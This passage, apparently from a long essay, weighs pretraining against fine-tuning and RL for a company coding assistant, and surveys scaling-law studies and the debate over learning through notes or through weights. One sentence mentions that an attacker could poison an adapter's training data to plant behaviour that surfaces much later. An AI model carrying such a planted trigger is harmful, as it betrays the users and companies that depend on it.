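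They didn't test whether better fine-tuning settings would have solved the problem, and warned that large models might behave differently. An assistant with billions of parameters and one company's repository to learn from is the opposite case, a large model with little data. Ossification in this sense is measured against a model with no pretraining, so it doesn't show whether very long pretraining makes a large model harder to adapt.

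### Larger models or longer pretraining

Hernandez and colleagues didn't vary the amount of pretraining text, so their formula can't tell a developer whether to build a larger model or to train the same one for longer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, varied both. They pretrained models of 1 billion to 16 billion parameters on up to 283 billion tokens, and fine-tuned them for translation and summarisation. Their results fit a multiplicative law:

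L = A × X^−α × D_f^−β + E

D_f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and X is either model size or the amount of pretraining data, each with its own A and α. E is the error that remains however much either of them grows. The rest is reducible, and the fitted exponents show how much of it each kind of doubling removes when fine-tuning updates all the weights:

| Task | Twice the model size | Twice the pretraining data | Twice the fine-tuning data |
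|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 30% | 14% | 10% |
| English–Chinese translation | 21% | 11% | 9% |
| Summarisation | 15% | 7% | 6% |

On every task, using a larger model helps more than pretraining for longer, but a developer that expects heavy use might still pretrain a smaller model for longer to reduce serving costs, as with overtraining. The figures for pretraining data come only from the 1-billion-parameter models, and Zhang and colleagues used intermediate checkpoints of one run instead of separate runs. They suspect that large and varied pretraining data matters more for creative tasks than for translation and summarisation.

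Because the factors multiply, a better base model reduces the reducible error by the same proportion whether a client has a thousand examples or a million. This supports the case for one shared model but makes budgeting difficult. If the cost of fine-tuning is roughly proportional to model size times data, a multiplicative law always favours the factor with the larger exponent, here model size, so the developer should keep enlarging the model and cutting the data without limit. A law that adds the two effects gives a specific best balance between model size and data.

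*Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) fits an additive law to models that search documents by meaning. For one compute budget, the best choice was BERT-Medium, an older, quite small language model, with about 41,200 training examples. The same budget would train the larger BERT-Base on only 21,700. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the multiplicative law predicted unseen results slightly better than the additive law for translation and slightly worse for summarisation, so the evidence for it is too weak to support an extreme allocation.

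The best fine-tuning method depends on how much data there is. Zhang and colleagues compared updating the whole model with two methods that freeze it and use less compute: LoRA adapters and prompt tuning, which trains only a short list of vectors placed before the input. With a few thousand examples, they recommend trying one of these two methods first. LoRA is the better choice with somewhat more data, and updating the whole model is worthwhile with millions of examples. The crossover points varied so much between tasks that a company would have to find its own.

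Enlarging the added parts hardly helped. Updating the whole model usually made it worse at learning from examples in its context, whereas training only the added parts preserved most of that ability. LoRA seems the natural choice for the coding assistant, which has one company's repository to learn from, and most of the assistant's quality will come from the base model.

### The transfer gap

A base model can help only as far as its pretraining text bears on the new task. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured that limit. He fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model from many points in its pretraining, on five kinds of data, and fitted this formula:

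L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. As p grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and leaves G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap. More pretraining on the same kind of text doesn't remove this gap, but fine-tuning data reduces its effect.

Barnett's fitted values make it possible to calculate what another doubling would have achieved at the end of the model's pretraining, after 143,000 steps:

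| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | Cut in reducible loss from twice the pretraining | Cut from twice the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Enron emails | 0.60 | 6.1% | 10.4% |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.7% | 8.2% |
| House cat genome | 0.55 | 0.6% | 14.6% |

Further pretraining is the better option only for the mathematics papers. For the encyclopedia, which describes people in a fictional universe, even unlimited pretraining would remove only about 2% of the reducible loss. A company's private conventions may be more like the encyclopedia, because a model can't learn the name of an internal library from public text. General programming skill is probably closer to the mathematics papers.

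The gap is hard to interpret alone, as the cat genome shows. Barnett expected a large gap, because DNA is nothing like English, but found a small one. He attributes this to the genome having little structure for any model to learn. The Enron emails have a similar gap, but further pretraining would help only a tenth as much on the genome, because its pretraining term had already fallen almost to zero. A developer should therefore compare the gap with how much further pretraining could help.

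That comparison also determines how to split a fixed budget. Setting the last dollar spent on pretraining and the last dollar spent on fine-tuning data to be equally useful gives

spending on fine-tuning data / spending on pretraining = (β/α) × (1 + G / (A × p^−α)).

With the encyclopedia's exponents and no gap, fine-tuning data would receive about 14% of the budget. Its share rises to 25% when the gap equals the remaining pretraining term, and to 65% when the gap is ten times as large. Barnett's calculations show the same shift from pretraining to data. A larger budget also raises the data's share, because the pretraining term keeps shrinking while the gap stays fixed.

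The formula also supports the argument that one model can serve every task. If a developer has a hundred equally important tasks of this kind instead of one, the ratio stays the same, but the fine-tuning spending is split among all hundred. Each task gets a small amount of data and the full benefit of the shared pretraining. Developers with more varied clients should put more into the base model.

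These figures rest on small fine-tuning sets and a single model size. Barnett suggests that larger models may have smaller gaps, which would strengthen the case for pretraining, but he didn't test this.

### An exact answer for a linear model

Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Pretrain-Fine-tune in Ridge Gradient Descent*, solved the allocation problem mathematically in a much simpler setting. Ridge regression fits a linear model while penalising large weights. In their version, the model takes k steps of gradient descent on the pretraining data and then ℓ steps on the fine-tuning data. A step costs c_p in the first stage and c_f in the second, and the total budget B is fixed:

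c_p k + c_f ℓ = B

With unlimited steps, pretraining would arrive at weights ŵ and fine-tuning at weights ŵ′, so the ideal update is Δ = ŵ′ − ŵ. With a limited budget, pretraining stops early at w_k, fine-tuning stops early at w′_ℓ, and the actual update is w′_ℓ − w_k. Buna and colleagues look for the split of the budget between pretraining and fine-tuning that brings the actual update closest to Δ. They measure closeness by the loss on the fine-tuning data when the actual update is added to ŵ.

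As in the earlier example with a single weight, gradient descent makes fast progress in directions where the loss curves sharply and slow progress in nearly flat ones. With a large enough budget, only the slowest direction that matters for the new task counts in each stage. If r_p and r_f are the rates at which the error shrinks in those two directions, the best share for pretraining approaches

(r_f / c_f) / (r_p / c_p + r_f / c_f).

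The stage that makes slower progress per unit of computing should get more of the computing. In one example with 400 weights and 80 data points in each stage, a step takes the same amount of computing in both, but pretraining's slowest direction improves 2.63 times as fast as fine-tuning's. Pretraining should then get 1 / (1 + 2.63), or 27.6% of the computing, and a search over every possible split found 27.2%. The formula gives pretraining about 9% if fine-tuning has 320 data points instead of 80, and about 80% if pretraining has 320 and fine-tuning has 80.

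None of these percentages applies to a language model, because the features in ridge regression stay fixed, while a neural network develops new ones during training, so its slow directions keep changing. The objective is also narrower than a developer's, since it measures how well the update fits the fine-tuning data already collected. That leaves out the main benefit Hernandez and colleagues found, which is that pretraining makes up for missing data. The objective also adds the update to perfectly pretrained weights, which a developer on a limited budget doesn't have.

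The qualitative results are more useful. The same base model can need different splits for different tasks, so no single ratio is right for every product. Giving either stage only a small, fixed number of steps becomes exponentially worse than a proportional split as the budget grows. Buna and colleagues show how to estimate the two slow rates without trying every split. A comparable estimate for real networks would be valuable, but they leave that to future work.

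### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Much of the training that now follows pretraining is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and a reward for good answers adjusts its weights. Before RL, developers usually fine-tune the model on worked examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning. RL provides a new way to test the case for pretraining, because experimenters can observe how fast the reward rises.

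Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran the whole sequence on chess, where they could afford to vary both stages. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and applied RL on puzzles with known solutions. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt followed

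R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref).

L_pt is the loss after pretraining, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL is the compute used for RL and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. A lower pretraining loss raises the score at a given amount of RL, and more pretraining tokens increase g, the improvement from each tenfold increase in RL. Longer pretraining therefore gave these models a higher starting score and also made them learn faster, which is the benefit meta-learning is supposed to provide, without any outer loop.

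Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematical text, before RL on mathematics problems. In both experiments, however, the pretraining data came largely from the same field as the later task. The results support longer pretraining, but neither experiment tested whether broad pretraining prepares a model equally well for an unfamiliar task.

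The best share of computing to use for RL grew with the total budget, rising from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Using their fitted law, the team estimated the best share at about 20% at budgets where a 50-million-parameter model was the best choice and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model was. A model trained on a small budget is weak and seldom finds a correct solution, so RL has little to reinforce. Once the model is competent, further pretraining adds less and RL adds more.

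The best balance between pretraining and RL also depends on whether the system gets more than one attempt. When a puzzle counted as solved if any of sixteen attempts succeeded, RL barely helped the larger models and sometimes hurt, so more pretraining was often the better use of computing. On hard puzzles, RL brought out some correct moves that the model had almost never played, but it also reinforced wrong ones. A coding assistant that can run tests on sixteen drafts would therefore gain less from RL than one that has to be right the first time.

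*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified pipeline in which the developer can also vary the supervised stage. In the model, a reward arrives only if every decision in a sequence is correct. With six decisions and a 50% chance of getting each one right, an average of one attempt in 64 earns the reward. At 90%, more than half do, so a period of supervised fine-tuning helps RL get started.

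Patel and colleagues find that pretraining takes the largest share of the budget, while RL's share first rises and then falls. Shen and colleagues found a steady rise in RL's share, but they kept the supervised stage fixed, so extra computing couldn't go there. Patel and colleagues also find that errors in the worked examples shift the best split towards RL. They use single-layer networks and don't count the cost of producing the examples, so the direction of these effects is more useful than the exact percentages.

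Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, argue that supervised fine-tuning and RL need different data. In their analysis, supervised fine-tuning works best with a small set of examples that are hard for the pretrained model, and too many examples dilute what it learned in pretraining. RL works best with a lot of data that isn't too difficult. They simplify RL considerably by treating it as ordinary regression on the final answer, but experiments with GPT-2 supported their conclusions. A company that collects examples for its assistant might therefore do better to fine-tune mainly on cases the model gets wrong than on everything it has.

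### Larger models and real costs

Other recent measurements partly support the case for a large shared model. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026), a study of particle-physics models, pretraining that included simulations of hypothetical new physics lowered the loss after fine-tuning at all twelve model sizes, and larger models benefited more. But a larger model also uses more computing per token, so a fixed RL budget allows fewer attempts and fewer updates, as *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar trade-off between size and training steps in models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

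*Know, then Draw* (2026) reports 1.50 units of pretraining for each unit of later training in a family of image generators, which gives the later stage 40% of the total. That figure comes from finding the best budget for each stage separately and adding the two, so it doesn't show that a 60–40 split beats the alternatives. It also leaves out the compute needed to run the frozen part of the model during the later stage.

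A unit of computing also costs more in RL than in pretraining. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL, because the model spends so much of RL generating text. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit of computing takes twice as much chip time in RL. If RL used 28% of the computing, the upper estimate from the chess experiments, it would then account for about 44% of the cost.

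The case for pretraining also assumes that lower pretraining loss leads to better results on real tasks. This held very consistently in the chess experiments. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on a wider range of tasks and found that performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the set-up could alter the trend completely. A developer planning a large pretraining run to improve one product should therefore fine-tune a few smaller models on that product's tasks first.

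Commercial developers have meanwhile moved a lot of spending to the later stages of training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that OpenAI increased pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and that leading developers then turned to large amounts of RL on top of pretrained models. RL may not be as inefficient as the title suggests. In a reply, Epoch AI argues that the data on how RL scales is thin and that RL has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

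This shift doesn't necessarily count against pretraining. According to the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its improvements came from later training alone. If so, one pretraining run supported several generations of products, which is a strong example of the reuse that makes pretraining worth its cost. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on a marketing blog, says Cursor disclosed that it used more computing for RL on Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. That RL share is well above the best one in the chess experiments, but those experiments counted the computing for both stages. For a company that already has a good base model, the pretraining money is spent, so it only has to decide whether more RL is worth its cost.

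## The dispute over learning in context or in weights

A company with a good base model may not need to train it further, because it can teach the model through its context and save anything worth remembering in files. Some commentators think this will cover nearly everything a model has to learn on the job. Others doubt that a model with fixed weights can improve with practice the way an employee does. The answer affects which training a developer should pay for, because a model that writes and uses notes well needs different preparation from one that learns quickly by updating its weights.

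*Continual Learning in Token Space* expresses the difference in a formula. An agent consists of learned text C and weights W, and its average loss over N tasks is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ((Cᵢ, Wᵢ), Tᵢ)

where Tᵢ is the i-th task. Learning in weights keeps C fixed and changes W from task to task, while learning in context keeps W fixed and changes C. A system can do both, so much of the disagreement is about how far text alone will go.

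### Learning from notes

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, became more optimistic about text as a way for AI systems to learn in February 2026, after working with two coding agents, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3. Before a complex project, Opus 4.6 would look through his earlier projects for similar problems. It might find that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months earlier, and allow for that step in the new plan. An engineer picks up this kind of knowledge over weeks of work, whereas the agent got it by reading files, with no change to its weights.

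The researcher Daniel Paleka sees no need for fine-tuning. In his short version of the method, all useful feedback goes into an instruction file, and any section that grows too long becomes a skill, a set of instructions for one kind of task, often with helper scripts. For the coding assistant, the rule about the date library would stay in the main file, and the twelve steps for publishing a new version would become a skill.

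The economist Samuel Hammond argues that learning in context already resembles a weight update. As a language model reads, it stores two vectors for each token, a key k and a value v, in the key–value cache. Given a query q, a simplified attention layer outputs Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q). A matrix M that starts at zero can be trained to turn each key into its value by reducing ½Σᵢ‖Mkᵢ − vᵢ‖². One gradient step of size 1 gives M = Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, so Mq equals the attention layer's output. In this simple case, reading a text has the same effect as training a small set of weights on it for one step. Real attention layers only approximate this, and the effect lasts only as long as the cache.

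A model that learns in context needs notes to carry the learning from one session to the next, and these take up space in its context. *Prosaic Continual Learning: When Memories Get Good* estimates how quickly that space would fill for a model with a context of 1 million tokens that needs half of it for the task at hand. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space lasts 500 days. These numbers are invented, and the higher rate is deliberately pessimistic, because most notes could point to longer documents on disk.

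The quality of the notes is a bigger problem than their length. To write a good note, a model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself would lack. Goedecke's blog post *What's so hard about continuous learning?* previews another post, about a paper in which skills helped models, but skills the models wrote themselves brought no benefit on average. Goedecke attributes this to how the paper generated the skills, and argues that self-written skills do work if the model writes them after doing the task.

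*When Memories Get Good* proposes training models to write better notes. After finishing a task, the model writes its notes, a new copy attempts further tasks with them, and the reward is roughly

R = Σⱼ score(task j, with the notes) − λ × (length of the notes)

where λ sets the penalty for length. About 89% of the later tasks would resemble the original, 10% would be quite different, and 1% would be identical. The different tasks are there to teach the model when to ignore its notes. The scheme is an untested sketch, but it is also a form of meta-learning, with an inner loop that writes a file and an outer loop that changes the weights so that the file is more useful. A developer that bets on files may therefore still have to pay for extra training.

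### The replacement argument

The best economic argument for files is that new models come out so often. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in February 2026 that anyone who puts local lessons into the weights has to repeat the work every few months or stay one model behind. Text files carry over to the new model, as in *When Memories Get Good*, where each new model takes over its predecessor's notes, compresses them, and continues the same job.

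Suppose it costs 3,000 dollars to train an assistant's weights on one company's repository and check the result, and this saves 500 dollars a month compared with keeping the same lessons in files. The company needs six months to recover the cost. If it moves to a new base model every four months, it saves only 2,000 dollars each time and loses 1,000. In general, changing the weights pays when

s × (T − d) > R

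Here R is the cost of retraining and checking, s is the monthly saving, T is the number of months between upgrades, and d is the delay before the retrained version is ready. With a one-month delay, the company in the example loses $1,500 per upgrade instead of $1,000.

The argument depends on R staying high, and it may not. Goedecke warns that a company would probably lose what its old model had learned, but a company that keeps its training examples and tests can run the training again. In the radiology example, labelling and the final run cost less than a tenth as much as all the experiments. Training a base model to learn faster could lower R further. The developer would also have to repeat that extra training for each new base model, but could spread the cost over all its customers.

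T may also be longer than the time between releases. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built 18 months of products on GPT-4o, many releases share a base model, and a company might be able to reuse its LoRA adapter across them. Goedecke thinks whether an adapter works on a new model depends partly on whether the architecture has changed.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to the podcaster, Mowshowitz applies similar reasoning to whole workplaces. Companies spend years training some employees before making a profit on them, but hardly anybody invests that much in adapting an AI system. He thinks investing less is sensible while models improve so quickly, but expects the larger investment to become more attractive soon, whether or not progress slows. Slower progress would itself favor learning in weights, because longer gaps between upgrades leave more time to recover the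 cost of retraining.

*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* objects that a new model doesn't replace local learning. Training next month's model on this month's successful coding sessions improves its general understanding of the world, but a particular job also requires a record of the current situation, which exists only in the context. Supporters of files would reply that files hold this record, but the objection is more serious for work that people can't easily write down.

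### The employee who improves

Patel bases his case for weight changes on work of that kind. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he describes spending more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips. The models of the time did these jobs passably but never improved. His human editors improved over months because they noticed many small things about the audience and his taste. He compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written advice to the next, who has never played either.

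Patel concedes that models do learn within a session. After he rewrote a few paragraphs of a joint essay, the model's suggestions for the next one became good, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Summarising the session didn't solve the problem. Claude Code sometimes undid an optimisation that had taken real effort because the summary left out the reason for it.

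Mowshowitz considers most of this fixable. A user could load a collection of edited paragraphs at the start of each session, and a programmer could give the reason for an optimisation in a code comment. For the saxophone, he would write a program that operates a robot. His answer for the essay is good because the lesson is already text. But the robot program changes the task, and someone who wants an assistant to develop judgement about an audience can't replace that judgement with a script.

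Other supporters of weight changes argue that models are bad at using large amounts of interrelated material in context. An assistant can look up which date library to use, but a design decision may depend on twenty facts from different documents, and the assistant has to recognise that all twenty are relevant. A model trained only on text from a century ago would probably produce more useful science after training on modern research than after reading 10 million tokens of it in context. This is an intuition rather than a measured result, and models are getting better at using long contexts, but it explains why giving an assistant more notes might not be enough.

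Patel adds an argument about memory in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The cache of Llama 3 70B grows by 320 kilobytes for every token the model reads. Its weights hold only about 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens it was pretrained on, roughly 35 million times less than the cache uses per token. At the cache's rate, the half-million tokens of notes in the earlier example would take up 160 gigabytes, while the model itself takes up 140. Patel acknowledges that newer designs can shrink the cache. Documents on disk also take up no cache until the model opens them. He also thinks that compressing information into weights helps people generalise, and that a perfect record of every session wouldn't do this.

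The difficulty is that gradient descent needs far more examples than learning in context does. Patel's preferred way around this is on-policy self-distillation, which uses what a model has learned in context to train its weights. The model attempts a task without the notes from a long session, and training moves its predictions towards those it would have made with them:

minimise over W: Σₜ KL(p_W(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | c, x, y₍<t₎))

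Here x is the task, y is the model's own attempt, c is the session's context, and KL measures the gap between two sets of predictions. Every token provides a training signal, so the model can learn more from one attempt than it can from the single reward in ordinary RL. The method can transfer only what the model learned in context, so it complements in-context learning instead of replacing it.

Mowshowitz's post reprints a response from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who agrees with much of Patel's original essay but sees no difference in kind between RL and learning on the job, since people mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust. In his view, current models are worse than people at checking their own work reliably and at learning a lot from each experience, but they are improving at both. He thinks fine-tuning with a little RL would solve Patel's podcast problems,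 but that nobody has yet turned it into an easy-to-use product. He also considers it plausible that better continual learning will come mainly from building on in-context learning.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in training them in advance to use Excel or a web browser. That seems too strong, because when millions of customers need the same skill, teaching it once takes fewer resources than having each copy learn it separately. The argument is stronger for skills that only a few customers need.

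### Controlled comparisons

The most direct test is *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents built on a 9-billion-parameter model a series of tasks, 109 in all, in four settings: one code repository, one database, one suite of applications and one simulated laboratory. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. Some agents kept records of past attempts in context, others updated a LoRA adapter, and others did both.

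Without any learning, the agents succeeded 28.8% of the time. The best way of using context raised this to 49.4%. Adding weight updates through GRPO, an RL method that reinforces attempts scoring above their group's average, raised it to 51.6%. Context alone therefore accounted for about nine tenths of the total gain. Combining context with weight updates by self-distillation, which is related to Patel's preferred method, had mixed effects.

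Records in context reduced how often an agent had to look things up, but also led it to skip inspecting and checking the current task. Training with GRPO restored some of that checking without bringing back the extra lookups. So context mainly supplied knowledge of the setting, and weight updates changed how the agent used that knowledge. This fits Greenblatt's emphasis on self-checking. But each series had only 21 to 44 tasks, closer to an employee's first weeks than to the six months Patel has in mind. The agent also received clear feedback from an automatic grader, which an editor's taste doesn't provide.

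Lessons stored as text can also be lost. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) used several methods to train one model on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. One method, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. It improved the financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. GEPA carried a single set of instructions from stage to stage, so a company could avoid some of this loss by keeping a separate instruction file for each kind of work. The assistant would then have to choose the right file. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a shared memory can bring a repair rule for one kind of bug into tasks where it doesn't belong.

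Combining learning in context with learning in weights may also make the weight updates more efficient. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, training that optimised both text and weights was up to three times more sample-efficient than RL on the weights alone. The text held details of the task, so the weights had to change less.

### Cost, privacy and control in products

| | Text in context and files | Changed weights |
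|---|---|---|
| Cost per use | The model rereads the notes, often at a discount | No notes to read, but separate versions are harder to serve |
| Persistence | Lasts in files, if the model loads the right one | Always active, but later training can overwrite it |
| Privacy | The customer can keep or delete the file | Hard to remove one customer's data from shared weights |
| Portability | A new model can read old files | Usually needs retraining |
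| Reversing errors | Edit one line or restore an old copy | Return to an earlier version and lose later lessons too |
| Sharing | Easy within a team, awkward between companies | One update can combine lessons from many users |

Rereading notes costs less than the number of tokens suggests because providers use prompt caching, which stores the computation for the unchanged beginning of an input and reuses it on the next request. Willison (2026), on a weblog about AI tools, quotes Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic's Claude Code team, who credits caching with making such products feasible. The team treats a low rate of reuse as a service incident. For one coding job in August 2026, Willison reports a bill of $23.28 for 32.5 million cached tokens, 0.7 million new input tokens and 148,000 output tokens, or about 70 cents per million tokens overall. Caching saves less for an assistant that constantly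 edits its notes, because a change near the top of the input requires reprocessing everything after it.

Giving each customer separate weights adds a serving cost that token prices don't reflect. A provider normally runs many customers' requests through the same weights together, and *When Memories Get Good* raises the question of what happens to that efficiency when each customer has its own version. Adapters reduce the problem because customers still share the base weights. According to Transformer, an adapter takes up only as much memory as a short iPhone video, so keeping old versions is also practical. But a company can't open an adapter and delete one mistaken lesson, as it could in a text file. Goedecke also warns that an attacker who gets harmful material into the training data could plant behaviour that shows up much later.

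Learning in shared weights has an advantage over learning in context when many users provide the same kind of feedback. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to code, learns from more than 400 million requests a day by predicting which suggestions programmers will accept. Patel, who gives that figure, says he hasn't seen a deployed model learn different things in its weights for different users, because a single user provides too little data. Written notes from different companies are also hard to combine, because they may reveal private code.

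Current products mostly follow this division. Claude keeps what it remembers about a user in a separate database, according to Transformer, while Google's Vertex AI lets business customers train LoRA adapters for Gemini. Claude Code also stores session logs on the user's machine, which Willison used to recover a prototype lost in a crash. The newsletter Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* counts more than 20 startups working on lasting improvement from use. It expects memory and instruction files to spread sooner than routine weight updates, because companies can inspect them and undo changes. One startup, Engram, is instead focusing on weights. In an interview with its founders published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Jessy Lin argues that the bottleneck is understanding a customer's changing context, and that this understanding belongs in the weights.

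### Where the predictions differ

Six months of work at one company would test the two views much better than a few dozen tasks. Two copies of an assistant could start from the same model, one learning only through files and the other through files and an adapter. If Patel is right, the files-only copy will stop improving once it has recorded the facts that are easy to write down, while the other will keep developing judgement. Mowshowitz and Paleka would expect good notes and examples to keep the gap small. The work would have to include tasks such as editing to a client's taste, because a test limited to naming conventions would favour files.

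The test should then introduce a new base model halfway through. If the replacement argument is right, the new model will read the old files and soon outperform the specially trained old one, even before anyone retrains the adapter. If the old model instead stayed ahead for many months, and the savings covered the cost of training and checking it, that would be strong evidence for learning in weights.

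A rougher test is whether coding companies sell training on a customer's code. Goedecke argues that if such training reliably taught a model how the code works, the big coding companies would already offer it as a standard feature. Greenblatt says they don't because developers have had easier improvements to make first. If developers make those improvements and still don't offer the feature, Goedecke's explanation will be more plausible.

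## How many tasks and how much use repay the extra training

The ability to learn a client's conventions is worth money only if clients use it. The break-even formula uses the number of tasks and the same saving for each. But clients can be so alike that one fixed set of habits suits them all, and some leave before the assistant has learned anything useful. A developer deciding how much to spend on faster learning therefore has to estimate the model's total use, how varied the later work will be, and how long each client will stay.

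### When it is better not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when an ability to learn is worth having at all. They used a two-armed bandit, a standard problem named after the slot machine, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two levers, or arms. The safe arm always pays 0. The risky arm's payouts vary around an average μ, which stays fixed for a lifetime of T pulls but changes from one lifetime to the next:

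μ ~ Normal(−1, σ_p²), and each payout r ~ Normal(μ, σ_l²)

Here σ_p measures how much the tasks differ and σ_l measures how noisy the feedback is. The risky arm loses 1 per pull on average, so a player who can't learn should always choose the safe one. A learner tries the risky arm n times and then keeps to whichever arm looks better. Its expected winnings are

V(n) = −n + (T − n) × E[μ × P(μ̂ > 0)]

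where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after the n trials. The first term is the cost of exploring. The second is the number of pulls left, multiplied by the average gain per pull from being able to switch to the risky arm when it looks profitable.

Suppose there is no noise, so a single pull reveals μ. If σ_p is 1, the option to switch is worth an average of 0.083 per pull. The exploratory pull loses 1 on average, so it is worthwhile only in lifetimes of 14 pulls or more. If the tasks are half as varied, with a σ_p of 0.5, the risky arm is rarely better and the option is worth only 0.0042 per pull. The lifetime then has to be about 237 pulls, which is about 17 times as long.

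Noise makes the change more abrupt. With σ_p = 1 and σ_l = 5, the best plan is not to explore at all until the lifetime reaches about 1,020 pulls, when it jumps to 25 exploratory pulls. No number in between is ever best, because each exploratory pull loses the same amount however many there are, but a few noisy results rarely justify changing arms. With a lifetime of 1,020, ten exploratory pulls lose 3.6 points on average, while 25 break even. V(n) therefore has one peak at zero and another at a larger n, and the best plan switches when the second peak becomes higher than the first.

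For a coding assistant, a lifetime is the number of times a convention matters before the client leaves. A written style guide is close to the noise-free case because the assistant can learn it in one reading, so learning it becomes worthwhile almost immediately. A reviewer's taste is closer to the noisy case, since the assistant might need dozens of accepted and rejected drafts to learn it, which is worthwhile only for a client who stays. If nearly all companies put their tests in the same folder, the developer should train the assistant to use that folder by default.

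Lange and Sprekeler then checked whether meta-learning finds these solutions. They trained small networks with memory, using an outer loop of reinforcement learning over many lifetimes. The networks learned to explore where exploring is optimal in theory, and elsewhere they settled on the safe arm and ignored the feedback. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. When they trained 1,000 networks from different starting weights on tasks where learning was slightly the better strategy, some never tried the risky arm. A developer that can afford only one large training run could therefore pay for an outer loop and still get a model that doesn't adapt.

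The length of the practice lifetimes matters too. In a small maze, the networks could collect a modest reward from a fixed place or search for larger ones that moved between lifetimes. Networks trained on short lifetimes always went to the fixed reward, while those trained on longer lifetimes learned to search. When Lange and Sprekeler tested networks on lifetimes that differed from those in training, performance fell as the mismatch grew. If the same holds for language models, outer-loop training on short sessions would prepare an assistant poorly for clients who stay a year.

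These were tiny networks in artificial games, so the thresholds don't carry over. But the calculation leaves out the training needed to produce the ability to learn, so it gives a minimum requirement. If learning doesn't produce a net gain during a typical client's stay, no number of clients will make up for the extra training in an outer loop. If it does, the average net gain per client is the saving to use in the break-even formula.

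### Teaching a known field from the start

A developer that knows its customers' field can instead include that field's material in pretraining. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares this method, called specialised pretraining, with the usual practice of saving the material for fine-tuning.

The team pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, almost all of it general web text. It used three specialised datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering music in symbolic notation, mathematical proofs and chemistry. In the specialised runs, one of these datasets made up between 0.1% and 5% of the text from the start, repeated as often as necessary. At 2%, the model went through the dataset 13 times, and at 5% about 33 times. The team then fine-tuned the ordinary and the specialised models on the same dataset. To make the comparison fair to the ordinary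 models, it tuned the learning rate and ended training when the test loss stopped falling.

| Field | Cut in test loss after fine-tuning | Reduction in pretraining tokens for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3B model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

The third column means that the specialised music model needed about 114 billion tokens to match what the ordinary one reached after 200 billion. The figure is 128 billion for proofs and 143 billion for chemistry.

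The last column compares the specialised 1B model with an ordinary 3B model that had the same 200 billion tokens of pretraining and the same fine-tuning. The 133% share for proofs means the small model overtook the large one. DatologyAI misreads this as beating the 3B model by 33%, but the 33% is a fraction of the gap between the ordinary 1B and 3B models. If a 1.5% cut in loss is 133% of that gap, the 3B model's advantage on proofs was only about 1.1%, and the specialised model finished roughly 0.4% ahead of it. By the same calculation, the larger model's advantage was 2.5% for music and 3.5% for chemistry. The share for proofs is so high partly because a larger model helped so little there.

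Small differences in loss can still matter in use. With 2% of the text from the specialised dataset, accuracy rose by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice mathematics problems and up to 4 on music theory questions.

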